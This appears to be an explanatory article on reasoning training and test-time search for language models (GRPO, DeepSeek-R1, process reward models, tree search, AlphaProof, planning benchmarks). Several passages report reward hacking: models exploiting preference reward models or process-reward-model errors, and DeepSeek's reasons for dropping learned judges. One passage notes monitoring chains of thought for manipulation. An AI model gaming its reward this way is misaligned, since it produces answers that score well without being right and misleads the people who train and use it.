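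If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. This matters a lot for hard questions. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has about a 15% chance of producing at least one correct answer in a group of 16. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, the chance falls to 0.16%. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* notes that rewards are especially scarce in subjects or styles of reasoning that are new to the model.

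For the fourth step, the program maximises this objective:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)\right], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid q)}$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ measures how much more likely the answer has become since the old model wrote it, and it starts at 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a common choice, the correct answer in the example stops contributing once it is 1.2 times as likely as before, because the clipped term stays at $1.2 \times 1.73 = 2.08$ however far the ratio rises. A wrong answer stops contributing once its ratio falls below 0.8. The limit is there because the answers come from a slightly outdated model. DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and divided them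 into 16 batches, so by the last batch the weights had already changed 15 times. In the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10, so the lower limit has no effect, because a ratio can't be negative. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, a tighter limit discarded the learning signal from many tokens, while a looser one risked unstable training.

The last term penalises the model for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, an earlier copy of itself. DeepSeek kept the penalty small ($\beta = 0.001$) and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps.

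An older algorithm, PPO, computes its advantages using a second network about as large as the model. This network predicts the final reward from a partial answer, which is difficult when the model may reverse itself later. In a test on mathematics problems, PPO came close to GRPO after careful tuning, so GRPO's main benefit seems to be that it is simpler and needs less compute.

Both algorithms share a limitation when the only reward comes at the end. GRPO applies the same advantage to every token of an answer, so if the model makes a mistake and then corrects it, training reinforces the mistake along with the correction. Over many questions this should roughly average out, because mistakes are more common in answers that fail. DeepSeek tried scoring individual steps and searching over them, but abandoned both.

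### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning alone

The clearest test of the method is R1-Zero, which Guo, Yang and colleagues described in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2025). They began with DeepSeek-V3 Base, which has 671 billion weights, and skipped supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning because they suspected that human examples would restrict what the model tried. In the prompt, they asked only for reasoning between one pair of tags and an answer between another. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct and the tags were in place, but not on the content of the reasoning.

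Over the training run, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with a majority vote over several attempts. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent, and the model began to review its own work, though nobody had given it examples of doing so.

Guo and colleagues attribute the longer reasoning entirely to the model's own adaptation, but they also changed the limit on answer length during training. They capped answers at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 of 10,400 steps, then doubled the cap, and both accuracy and length jumped. The model's use of the word "wait" rose sharply after step 8,000, which they call an "aha moment", so this rise may partly reflect the higher limit.

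DeepSeek reports that the base model's pretraining data included a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. To check whether those answers explained the result, the company trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model released before o1, in the same way. It scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version, and the gain on the 2025 exam was about as large. So a model can learn to reason this way without having read o1's output. But DeepSeek's earlier attempts with other small models, including one with 7 billion weights, brought no meaningful improvement on the AIME. What the base model has already learned evidently makes a big difference.

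### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. The model was also poor at following instructions about how to format an answer, which the IFEval benchmark tests. To build a usable product, DeepSeek started again from the base model and alternated supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | IFEval | Codeforces rating |
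|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | 77.9% | 46.6% | 1,444 |
| 1. Fine-tuning on a few thousand readable chains of thought | 59.0% | 71.7% | 1,534 |
| 2. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems | 74.0% | 72.0% | 1,687 |
| 3. Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 78.1% | 1,746 |
| 4. Reinforcement learning on all kinds of request (final R1) | 79.8% | 83.3% | 2,029 |

The examples for stage 1 came mostly from R1-Zero. DeepSeek kept answers that were correct and readable, had another model tidy them and had people check the results. In stage 2, DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language, which made the model slightly worse at coding but its output easier to read. For stage 3, the model from stage 2 wrote several answers per question, and DeepSeek kept the correct ones, which made up about 600,000 of the stage 3 examples. The rest covered tasks such as writing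 and translation.

Stage 4 added reward models, networks trained to judge helpfulness and safety. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that reward models come after automatic checks because new reasoning skills are fragile and need the more dependable checks first. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps because the model exploited them when they were used for longer.

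The final model, R1, improved on R1-Zero most in following instructions and producing answers users liked, but it scored lower on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%), and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%). R1 could not use tools, and it received little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long to run. Agents need a further kind of training, in which the model takes many steps with tools before it gets a score.

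DeepSeek says R1-Zero and R1 together took 147,000 GPU hours, which comes to $294,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. That leaves out the base model, which cost far more.

### Copying the reasoning into smaller models

Once a model can reason, smaller models can learn from its text through distillation, in which a student model imitates a stronger teacher. DeepSeek fine-tuned several open Qwen and Llama models on the 800,000 examples from stage 3, with no reinforcement learning. Even the smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 28.9% on the 2024 AIME, about three times GPT-4o's score.

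DeepSeek also trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights both ways.

| Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, over 10,000 steps | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

Distillation worked much better than reinforcement learning on the small model and took much less compute. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen reasoning that the small model happens to produce itself, while distillation trains it on complete solutions from R1 that it might almost never have found.

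In ordinary distillation, as in other training by imitation, the student gets no practice in continuing from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation lets the student write the answer $y$ and uses the teacher to correct it token by token. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{student}}}\left[\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid q, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid q, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

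where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities for the next token are from the teacher's. The student practises on its own text, as in reinforcement learning, but it gets a signal at every token instead of a single score at the end. Alibaba's Qwen team used this for the smaller Qwen3 models in 2025 and reported better results than with reinforcement learning for about a tenth of the GPU hours. In 2026, the developers of GLM-5 and Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade 2 used it to repair a different problem. Training in one subject tends to weaken skills from an earlier stage, so they took earlier versions of the model as teachers to restore them.

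### What the laboratories disclose

DeepSeek published R1's weights, its reward rules, the settings of its training runs and the methods that failed, but only samples of the data. In the same month, January 2025, Moonshot AI described a similar approach for Kimi k1.5, also without a value network. The developers of Qwen3 and GLM-4.5 published the order of their training stages, and Nvidia has also released much of the training data for its Nemotron models. Olmo 3 is the most open of these models, with its data, code and intermediate versions publicly available.

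OpenAI has been far less open about o1. Its announcement describes what the model learned but not how, and gives no algorithm, reward, data or model size. Another model summarises the chain of thought, and users see only the summary. OpenAI's reasons for hiding the original include the user experience and competitive advantage. It also wants to monitor the reasoning for signs of manipulation, which it believes works only if training does not push the chain of thought to look acceptable. Hiding the text also makes it harder for competitors to distil it.

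Anthropic's account is similarly brief. When the company introduced extended thinking with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it wrote that the model had learned this through reinforcement learning. Anthropic initially showed users the raw reasoning, but later Claude models mostly show summaries.

R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, almost the same as the 79.2% scored by the December 2024 version of o1. A simple recipe with rewards for correct answers was therefore enough to reach o1's level, though OpenAI may have used a different one. The open recipes are only indirect evidence about the closed models of 2026.

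### Does the training create ability?

When R1-Zero goes from 15.6% to 77.9%, it may have learned to solve problems that were beyond the base model. Or the base model could already solve them but usually didn't. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate these possibilities with a measure called pass@k. The model gets $k$ attempts at each problem, and the problem counts as solved if any of them is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

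$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

On a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model solves each in 5% of attempts. After training, the model solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 5% to 45%. With 128 attempts per problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model would still solve only the first.

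Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when allowed tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell while single-attempt accuracy rose. The base model also already assigned fairly high probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote. Distillation, by contrast, extended the range of problems a model could solve.

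A model could guess an AIME answer correctly, since each is a whole number from 0 to 999, so the researchers read the chains of thought for the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid chain for five of the six AIME problems they could judge, and for 24 of 25 on an easier test. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a solution has to pass a set of tests.

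A better objection is that the training was small in scale. Many of the models in the study had 7 to 32 billion weights, and the main mathematics runs used two fairly easy sets of problems. One programming model was trained for 832 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. Yue and colleagues restrict their conclusion to current methods and suggest that longer training and interaction with an environment might overcome the limit.

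In ProRL, a study from May 2025, Nvidia researchers tested longer training by running a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They periodically reset the reference model so that learning could continue. The trained model beat its base at pass@k on many tasks, including some logic puzzles that the base model failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest, and small or absent where it was already strong, as in much of mathematics. Yue and colleagues had tested mostly mathematics and code, so the two results conflict less than their titles suggest.

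*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training makes a model better at simple sub-tasks it can already solve, and that the model then combines them into chains of reasoning that the base model did not produce. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and the base model gets each right 60% of the time. It completes the whole chain about four times in 100,000 attempts, so its chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts is less than 1%. If training raises accuracy on each step to 95%, the model solves the problem in 36% of single attempts. By the standard of pass@256, this is a new ability, even though the base model could already do each step.

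The benefit also depends on which problems the model practises. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) studied this using artificial problems to control what the model had seen in pretraining. Reinforcement learning extended the range of solvable problems only if pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were just beyond what the model could do reliably. One would expect this from the GRPO formula, because problems that are too easy or too hard produce groups with identical rewards. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise claims that a curriculum, a planned progression of problems, can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model.

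On balance, short training on familiar kinds of problem mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do. Longer training on well-chosen problems can extend what a model can solve, but only by building on sub-tasks the model sometimes gets right. How far this can go is unknown, because the controlled experiments used small models, and the companies with the largest training runs don't publish pass@k curves for their base models.

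Greater reliability makes a model much more useful as an agent, even if the model gains no new abilities. A base model that finds the refund error once in 100 attempts would be little use to the shop, because the owner would have to look through 99 wrong repairs to find the right one. Many attempts help only if the good one can be identified. OpenAI entered a model derived from o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where it scored 213 points with the permitted 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal, because the contest's own tests identified the programs that worked.

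## Searching over possible reasoning steps

A simple form of search is to write thousands of programs and use a contest's tests to find the ones that work. Every search involves generating alternatives, scoring them and choosing where to continue. Methods differ in whether they generate a whole answer, a step of reasoning or one line of a proof before scoring it. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, as opposed to during training.

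### Many answers, one choice

Majority vote needs no separate scorer. The program samples $k$ chains of thought for the same question, ignores the reasoning and returns the most frequent final answer:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \#\{i : y^{(i)} = y\}$$

The right answer can win a vote with less than half the votes, as long as it is the most common answer. If a model reaches it 30% of the time and no single mistake turns up more than 10% of the time, the right answer will almost always win over 100 samples. But if one mistake turns up 40% of the time, taking more samples makes that mistake more likely to win. Voting also requires answers that can match exactly, so it works better for numbers than for proofs or repaired programs.

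Best-of-N replaces the vote with a verifier, which is anything that judges whether an answer is right. The program samples $N$ answers and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of being right. Ten independent attempts then contain at least one right answer with probability $1 - 0.8^{10} = 0.89$. The program still has to find it. Suppose the verifier accepts every right answer but also 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts it accepts all 20 right answers and 8 of the 80 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right 20 times in 28, or 71% of the time. In general, with a chance $p$ per attempt and a share $f$ of wrong answers accepted,

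$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

| Chance per attempt | $f$ = 10% | $f$ = 1% | $f$ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 71% | 96% | 100% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 100% |

A verifier that is good enough for easy questions can therefore be nearly useless for hard ones, where people need search most. Extra attempts don't fix this. In the 20% example, a program that picks at random among the accepted answers picks a right one 69% of the time after ten attempts. This rises to 71% after 100 attempts, and more attempts don't raise it further, even though about 20 of the 100 answers are right. Picking the answer with the highest score can do better, or worse if the verifier gives its top scores to wrong answers.

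### Scoring each step

Where no automatic check exists, developers train a network to act as the verifier. An outcome reward model estimates from a complete solution how likely the final answer is to be right. A process reward model (PRM) estimates whether each step is correct. In the notation of *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), the score of step $x_t$ in a solution to question $q$ is

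$$p_t = \text{PRM}([q, x_{1:t-1}], x_t)$$

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) tested whether a reward model trained on final answers or one trained on individual steps, called a process reward model (PRM), makes the better verifier. They kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed and compared how well each verifier chose among them. People labelled 800,000 steps as positive, negative or neutral, across 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics. The researchers prioritised showing labellers wrong solutions that the current PRM rated highly, because the PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each.

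"Let's Verify Step by Step" scores a whole solution by multiplying the scores that its process reward model (PRM) gives each step. Ten steps at 0.98 each give 0.82, and lowering one of them to 0.1 reduces the product to 0.08. On 500 held-out MATH problems, with up to 1,860 solutions per problem, the PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2%. The outcome model did only slightly better than majority vote, and the PRM's lead over both grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from newer exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with 100 solutions per question, the PRM got 72.9% right, the outcome model 63.8% and majority vote 61.3%.

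The two verifiers were trained on different data, which weakens the comparison. Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated it with small models trained on identical solutions, with the large PRM supplying the labels instead of humans, and step labels again produced the better verifier. Part of the reason is that checking only the final answer also rewards solutions that reach it by faulty reasoning.

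Labels like these are expensive, so later projects generated them automatically. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the method, which cuts a solution off after a given step and has the model finish it many times. If 12 of 16 continuations reach the right answer, the step gets a score of 0.75. The score estimates how likely that model is to reach the right answer from that point. A strong model can recover from a mistake, so an incorrect step can still score well.

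### When more search makes things worse

Once a program can score unfinished solutions, it can drop the bad ones early. In beam search with 16 candidates and a width of 4, the model writes 16 possible first steps, the process reward model (PRM) scores them, and the program keeps the best four. The model then writes four next steps for each of these, which brings the total back to 16, and the program repeats this until the solutions are complete.

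In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared beam search with best-of-N and lookahead search. In lookahead search, the model writes up to three more steps before the PRM gives a score. They used a version of Google's PaLM 2 on the same 500 MATH problems, with up to 256 solutions per problem. They first tried training a PRM on the OpenAI labels, but even best-of-N easily found wrong answers that it scored highly, perhaps because GPT-4 had written the labelled solutions. They used labels from continuations instead.

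With a small budget, beam search clearly beat best-of-N. With a large one it often did worse, and lookahead search, the most elaborate of the three, generally did worst for the same amount of computation. On easy problems beam search lost accuracy as its budget grew, on fairly hard ones it consistently helped, and on the hardest fifth no method made much progress. Snell and colleagues think the search was exploiting the PRM's errors. Some of the solutions it found were padded with repetitive steps and others were only one or two steps long, yet the PRM scored them highly. A more thorough search looks at more candidates, so it finds more solutions that the PRM overrates.

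Choosing the method to suit each problem's difficulty nearly matched best-of-N with a quarter of the computation, for example 16 solutions instead of 64. However, the researchers estimated difficulty from 2,048 sampled answers per problem and didn't count that computation. They also fine-tuned a model to revise its own answers repeatedly. The model turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so it too needed a vote or a verifier to pick the best version. Using all the computation for revisions worked best on easy problems, while hard ones often also needed some new answers written from scratch.

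Researchers also compared spending computation on search with spending it on a larger model. Pretraining a larger model takes extra computation up front, and running it takes more for every question, while search adds computation only when a question is asked. On easy and medium problems, the small model with extra test-time compute could beat a model about 14 times its size, especially when the expected number of questions was low. On the hardest problems, the larger model was the better use of computation.

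*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with one billion weights can beat one with 405 billion on the same held-out set, MATH-500, if the search method is well chosen. It also reports that the best method depends heavily on the model, the PRM and the difficulty of the problem. These gains may not carry over to other subjects. According to research cited in *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), existing PRMs typically fail on problems harder than those in MATH and the grade-school set GSM8K.

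### Tree of Thoughts

A PRM needs its own training. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) instead prompted GPT-4 both to propose steps and to judge them, and wrote an ordinary search program around it. Their best-known test is the Game of 24, in which the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution starts with 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. Then 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24.

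In each round, GPT-4 proposes several equations and rates the numbers that remain after each one as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", three times per candidate. An opening such as 10 × 13 = 130 leaves numbers too large to bring back down to 24. The program keeps the five best candidates and continues from them, which makes this a breadth-first search. The method can also search depth-first, where the program follows the most promising line until GPT-4 judges it hopeless, then backs up and tries the next.

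| Method, on 100 fairly hard games | Solved |
|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 4% |
| Majority vote over 100 chains | 9% |
| At least one of 100 chains correct | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping 1 candidate | 45% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping 5 candidates | 74% |

In about half the games, at least one of the 100 chains was correct, but correct chains were too rare to win the vote. About 60% of the chains had already failed after the first equation, so judging that equation before continuing helped a lot.

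*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that the search also took about 280 model calls per game, four for each of about 70 positions. The game suits the method unusually well, because solutions take three steps and a hopeless position is often easy to recognise. A short conventional program can solve every game by trying all the combinations.

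### Monte Carlo tree search

Breadth-first search never returns to a candidate it has dropped. Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind's game programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero made famous, keeps the whole tree, so it can go back to any branch. Each round of the AlphaZero version has four stages.

1. From the starting state, the program repeatedly follows the action with the highest selection score until it reaches a state it hasn't yet expanded.
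2. A policy network proposes actions there, and the program adds the resulting states to the tree.
3. A value network estimates how promising the position is.
4. The program passes this estimate back along the path and updates the averages and visit counts.

The selection score, slightly simplified, is

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{N(s,a) + 1}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value that action $a$ has shown so far, $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability the policy gives it, $N(s,a)$ is the number of visits, and $c$ sets how much the search explores. The second term is large for actions that the policy favours but the search has seldom tried. Take a state with 16 visits so far and $c = 1$:

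| Action | $Q$ | $\pi$ | Visits | Selection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.5 | 12 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.70 |

The program tries B next, although A looks better so far. If the visit leaves B's value at 0.50, B's score falls to 0.75 while A's rises to 0.76, and the search returns to A.

### Why it works for AlphaProof

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's application of this method to mathematics. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step. A state is what remains to be proved, and an action is a tactic, a short command that advances the proof. A network with 3 billion weights proposes tactics and estimates how many more the proof will need. When a tactic splits the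 goal into parts, the search favours the part that looks hardest, because the proof fails if any part does.

A Gemini model translated about a million problems into roughly 80 million Lean statements for training. A mistranslation did little harm, since AlphaProof could still practise by proving or disproving the resulting statement. The main training run took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip).

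| Computation per problem | Past International Mathematical Olympiads | Putnam undergraduate competition |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Further training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Further training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The olympiad column leaves out geometry. Searching 360 times as long added 10 to 12 points. To improve further, AlphaProof generated hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem it was trying to solve and trained on them. At the 2024 olympiad it solved three of the five non-geometry problems this way, taking two to three days for each. A separate geometry system solved a fourth problem, and the combined score of 28 points was equivalent to a silver medal.

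Search keeps helping here because Lean puts AlphaProof in the $f = 0$ column of the first table. In the PaLM 2 experiments, the PRM both guided the search and judged the result, so its errors ended up in the answers. AlphaProof's value estimates only guide the search, so wrong estimates make it slower but don't let a false proof through. Lean also rejects invalid tactics immediately and lets the program save any state and return to it.

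However, Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Experts translated the olympiad problems by hand. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) applied their agent to open problems posed by Paul Erdős. The agent proved two statements in which "density" had the wrong technical meaning, and it also solved the corrected versions.

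Their work suggests that the checker matters more than elaborate search. The most complex agent kept a shared pool of partial proofs, ranked them with a second model, chose among them with a formula related to the one above and could call AlphaProof as a tool. It solved 9 of 353 problems at a few hundred dollars each. The researchers then tried those nine with a basic agent, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a proof, reads Lean's error messages and tries again, without a tree search. Over 100 independent attempts per problem, the basic agent solved all nine. It cost two to five times as much as the complex agent on two of the problems and about half as much on most of the others. Neither AlphaProof's tree search alone nor the basic agent with smaller Gemini models solved any of them. The nine are a biased sample because the researchers chose problems the complex agent had already solved. Still,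 a strong model with exact feedback evidently needs much less search than AlphaProof did in 2024.

### The Q* reports

In late 2023 many observers expected this kind of tree search to improve language models' reasoning. Days after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) cited two unnamed people who said that staff had written to the board about a discovery that could threaten humanity. Reports called the discovery Q*, pronounced "Q-star", and said it had solved grade-school mathematics problems. The Peak's *OpenAI and the Case of the Mystery Letter* pointed out that neither Reuters nor The Information had seen the letter, and that a source had told The Verge no such letter existed or had played a role in the dismissal. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Made AI Breakthrough Before Ousting Of Sam Altman*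 relates that several sources confirmed to Reuters that an "AI scientist" team existed, and that one person said it was exploring ways to improve existing models' reasoning.

Outsiders speculated from the name that Q* might be a search over reasoning steps, guided by learned values. Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the value of each action, and A* is a classic algorithm for finding the shortest path. OpenAI had published its work on PRMs six months earlier, which made the theory plausible.

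OpenAI has not published a description of Q*. Press reports in July 2024 identified it as an earlier name for a project called Strawberry, and o1 appeared that September. In announcing o1, OpenAI credited reinforcement learning on the chain of thought and didn't mention tree search. Outsiders may have been right that OpenAI was combining language models with reinforcement learning, but no public information confirms that it used tree search.

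### Why DeepSeek gave up on both methods

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts DeepSeek's published reasons for dropping PRMs and Monte Carlo tree search, which it tried early in the development of R1. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step and harder to judge whether a step is correct. A learned judge also leads to reward hacking, in which the model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring, so developers have to keep retraining the judge. Tree search had too many options to explore, because a language model picks each token from a vocabulary of around 100,000, while a chess position offers only a few dozen legal moves. Limiting the branches left the search stuck on mediocre solutions. DeepSeek also couldn't train a value model good enough to guide the search, so the language model didn't improve through its own searches.

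These objections apply to some systems more than others. AlphaProof chooses among a limited sample of whole tactics instead of single tokens, and Lean gives its value network reliable outcomes to learn from. *DeepSearch* (2025) also builds its tree from whole reasoning steps, using Monte Carlo tree search during reinforcement learning to find solutions to train on. The OpenAI experiment succeeded with a PRM, but used it only to choose among finished solutions. During training, a model can adapt to the reward model's weaknesses over thousands of training steps, which is also why DeepSeek limited R1's training on preference rewards.

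Steps are even harder to score when an agent takes them. When the shop's agent decides to look at some refund rows, no one can tell whether that step was correct until the fault turns up. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that PRMs for agents have to estimate an action's quality from eventual outcomes, and proposes using programs to check steps wherever possible. For instance, a program can check whether an edited file still compiles, but not whether the edit was a good idea.

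### Search inside one chain of thought, and several chains at once

A reasoning model can carry out something like a search in its own text. When checking the March totals, it might suspect a duplicated order, work out what that would look like in the file, find no match and turn to the refunds. This resembles a depth-first search in which the model proposes the branches, judges them and decides when to back up. Failed branches stay in the text, so the model can build on them in later ones, whereas in best-of-N it produces each attempt without access to the others. But no program ensures that the model covers the alternatives, and it may keep returning to the same ideas or settle on an answer too early.

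*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that R1-Zero came to explore alternative approaches during its training. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, R1 uses more tokens on hard problems than on easy ones, whereas majority voting with a fixed number of samples does not adjust to difficulty, but R1 still reasons too long about some simple questions. We can only guess whether the network has learned anything like the value estimates of a tree search.

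One long chain of reasoning is slow because each token has to wait for the one before. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared longer chains with majority votes over parallel chains, using a reasoning model with 32 billion weights on MATH-500. The longer chains used fewer tokens for the same accuracy, but the parallel chains could reach it up to 1.6 times faster.

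Several companies now sell modes that explore several lines of reasoning in parallel. Google introduced Deep Think for Gemini 2.5 in 2025 and later offered it with Gemini 3.1. Google says the mode generates many ideas at once and can revise or combine them before answering. OpenAI says GPT-5 pro uses parallel test-time compute, and xAI presented Grok 4 Heavy as several agents that work on a problem together and compare results. The companies don't say how many chains run, whether the chains exchange information, or whether the final answer is chosen by a vote, a trained verifier or the model itself. Claims that such a mode uses best-of-N or tree search are therefore inferences from its price and speed.

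For the high-compute coding results it published with Claude 4 in May 2025, Anthropic sampled several fixes for each bug, discarded those that broke the project's existing tests, and used a scoring model to choose among the rest.

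## Planning and predicting the effects of actions

When an agent has several possible fixes for a bug, it can run the tests and discard the fixes that fail. Some actions can't be tested this way. If the shop's agent overwrites the order file before making a copy, running a test afterward won't restore the old file, so the agent has to get the order of its steps right before it acts.

AI researchers define planning as finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given starting state to a goal. A text can read like a plan without meeting this definition. "Back up the orders, correct the refund line, reprint the reports" sounds sensible, but it fails if the backup drive is full. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that many claims about language models are based on confusing such text with an actual plan.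 When a model describes how to plan a wedding, for example, nobody carries out the description step by step, so nobody finds out whether the steps work together.

### A plan that a program can check

Blocksworld, a standard planning problem, has coloured blocks on a table and a hand that moves one block at a time. A state $s$ is the set of facts that are true. Each action $a$ has preconditions, facts that it adds and facts that it deletes. The action is possible only if its preconditions hold, and it then produces the next state $s'$:

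$$\text{pre}(a) \subseteq s, \qquad s' = (s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a)$$

Suppose the red block is on the blue one, the yellow block is on the orange one, and the goal is to have orange on red. The shortest plan has four steps.

| Action | Must be true before | True afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unstack yellow from orange | Hand empty, yellow on orange, nothing on yellow | Hand holds yellow, nothing on orange |
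| 2. Put down yellow | Hand holds yellow | Yellow on the table, hand empty |
| 3. Pick up orange | Hand empty, orange on the table, nothing on orange | Hand holds orange |
| 4. Stack orange on red | Hand holds orange, nothing on red | Orange on red, hand empty |

A plan that leaves out step 2 still reads well, but step 3 is impossible because the hand is holding the yellow block. A validation program finds this error by updating the facts after each action and checking the next action's preconditions.

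This problem comes from *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a set of planning tests for language models. GPT-4 solved it in six steps, which included unnecessarily taking the red block off the blue one. The plan still passes the main test, which accepts any valid plan. GPT-4 produced a valid plan for 34.3% of 600 such problems, each with three to five blocks.

### The same puzzle under other names

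The web has many descriptions of stacking blocks, so a model might produce a correct plan from memory. To test for this, PlanBench includes Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same problems and rules but misleading names. "Pick up" becomes "attack", "hand empty" becomes "harmony" and "clear" (nothing on top) becomes "province". Step 3 is now "attack object c", which requires province, planet and harmony. Another version uses random strings as names. These changes don't affect a classical planner, a conventional program that searches for valid action sequences, because it uses only the structure of the rules.

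| Valid plans | Ordinary names | Misleading names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.3% | 4.3% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% | – |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |
| Fast Downward (classical planner) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The GPT-4 prompts included one worked example, while the prompts for the other two models included none. The figures for Llama and o1-preview come from *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), for which Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested o1-preview within a week of its release.

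A drop in performance under new names shows that a model was relying on familiar words, but it doesn't show that the model can't reason at all. People would probably also find "attack" a confusing name for picking something up. Stronger evidence is that GPT-4 reached only 10% when the prompt supplied the translation back into ordinary Blocksworld. If it could combine translating and planning, two skills it already had, it should have come close to its usual 34%.

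Reasoning training greatly improved planning in o1, but mostly on small problems. o1-preview solved about 24% of 110 larger problems that used ordinary names and needed at least 20 steps each. Given another 100 problems with impossible goals, it recognised 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54.

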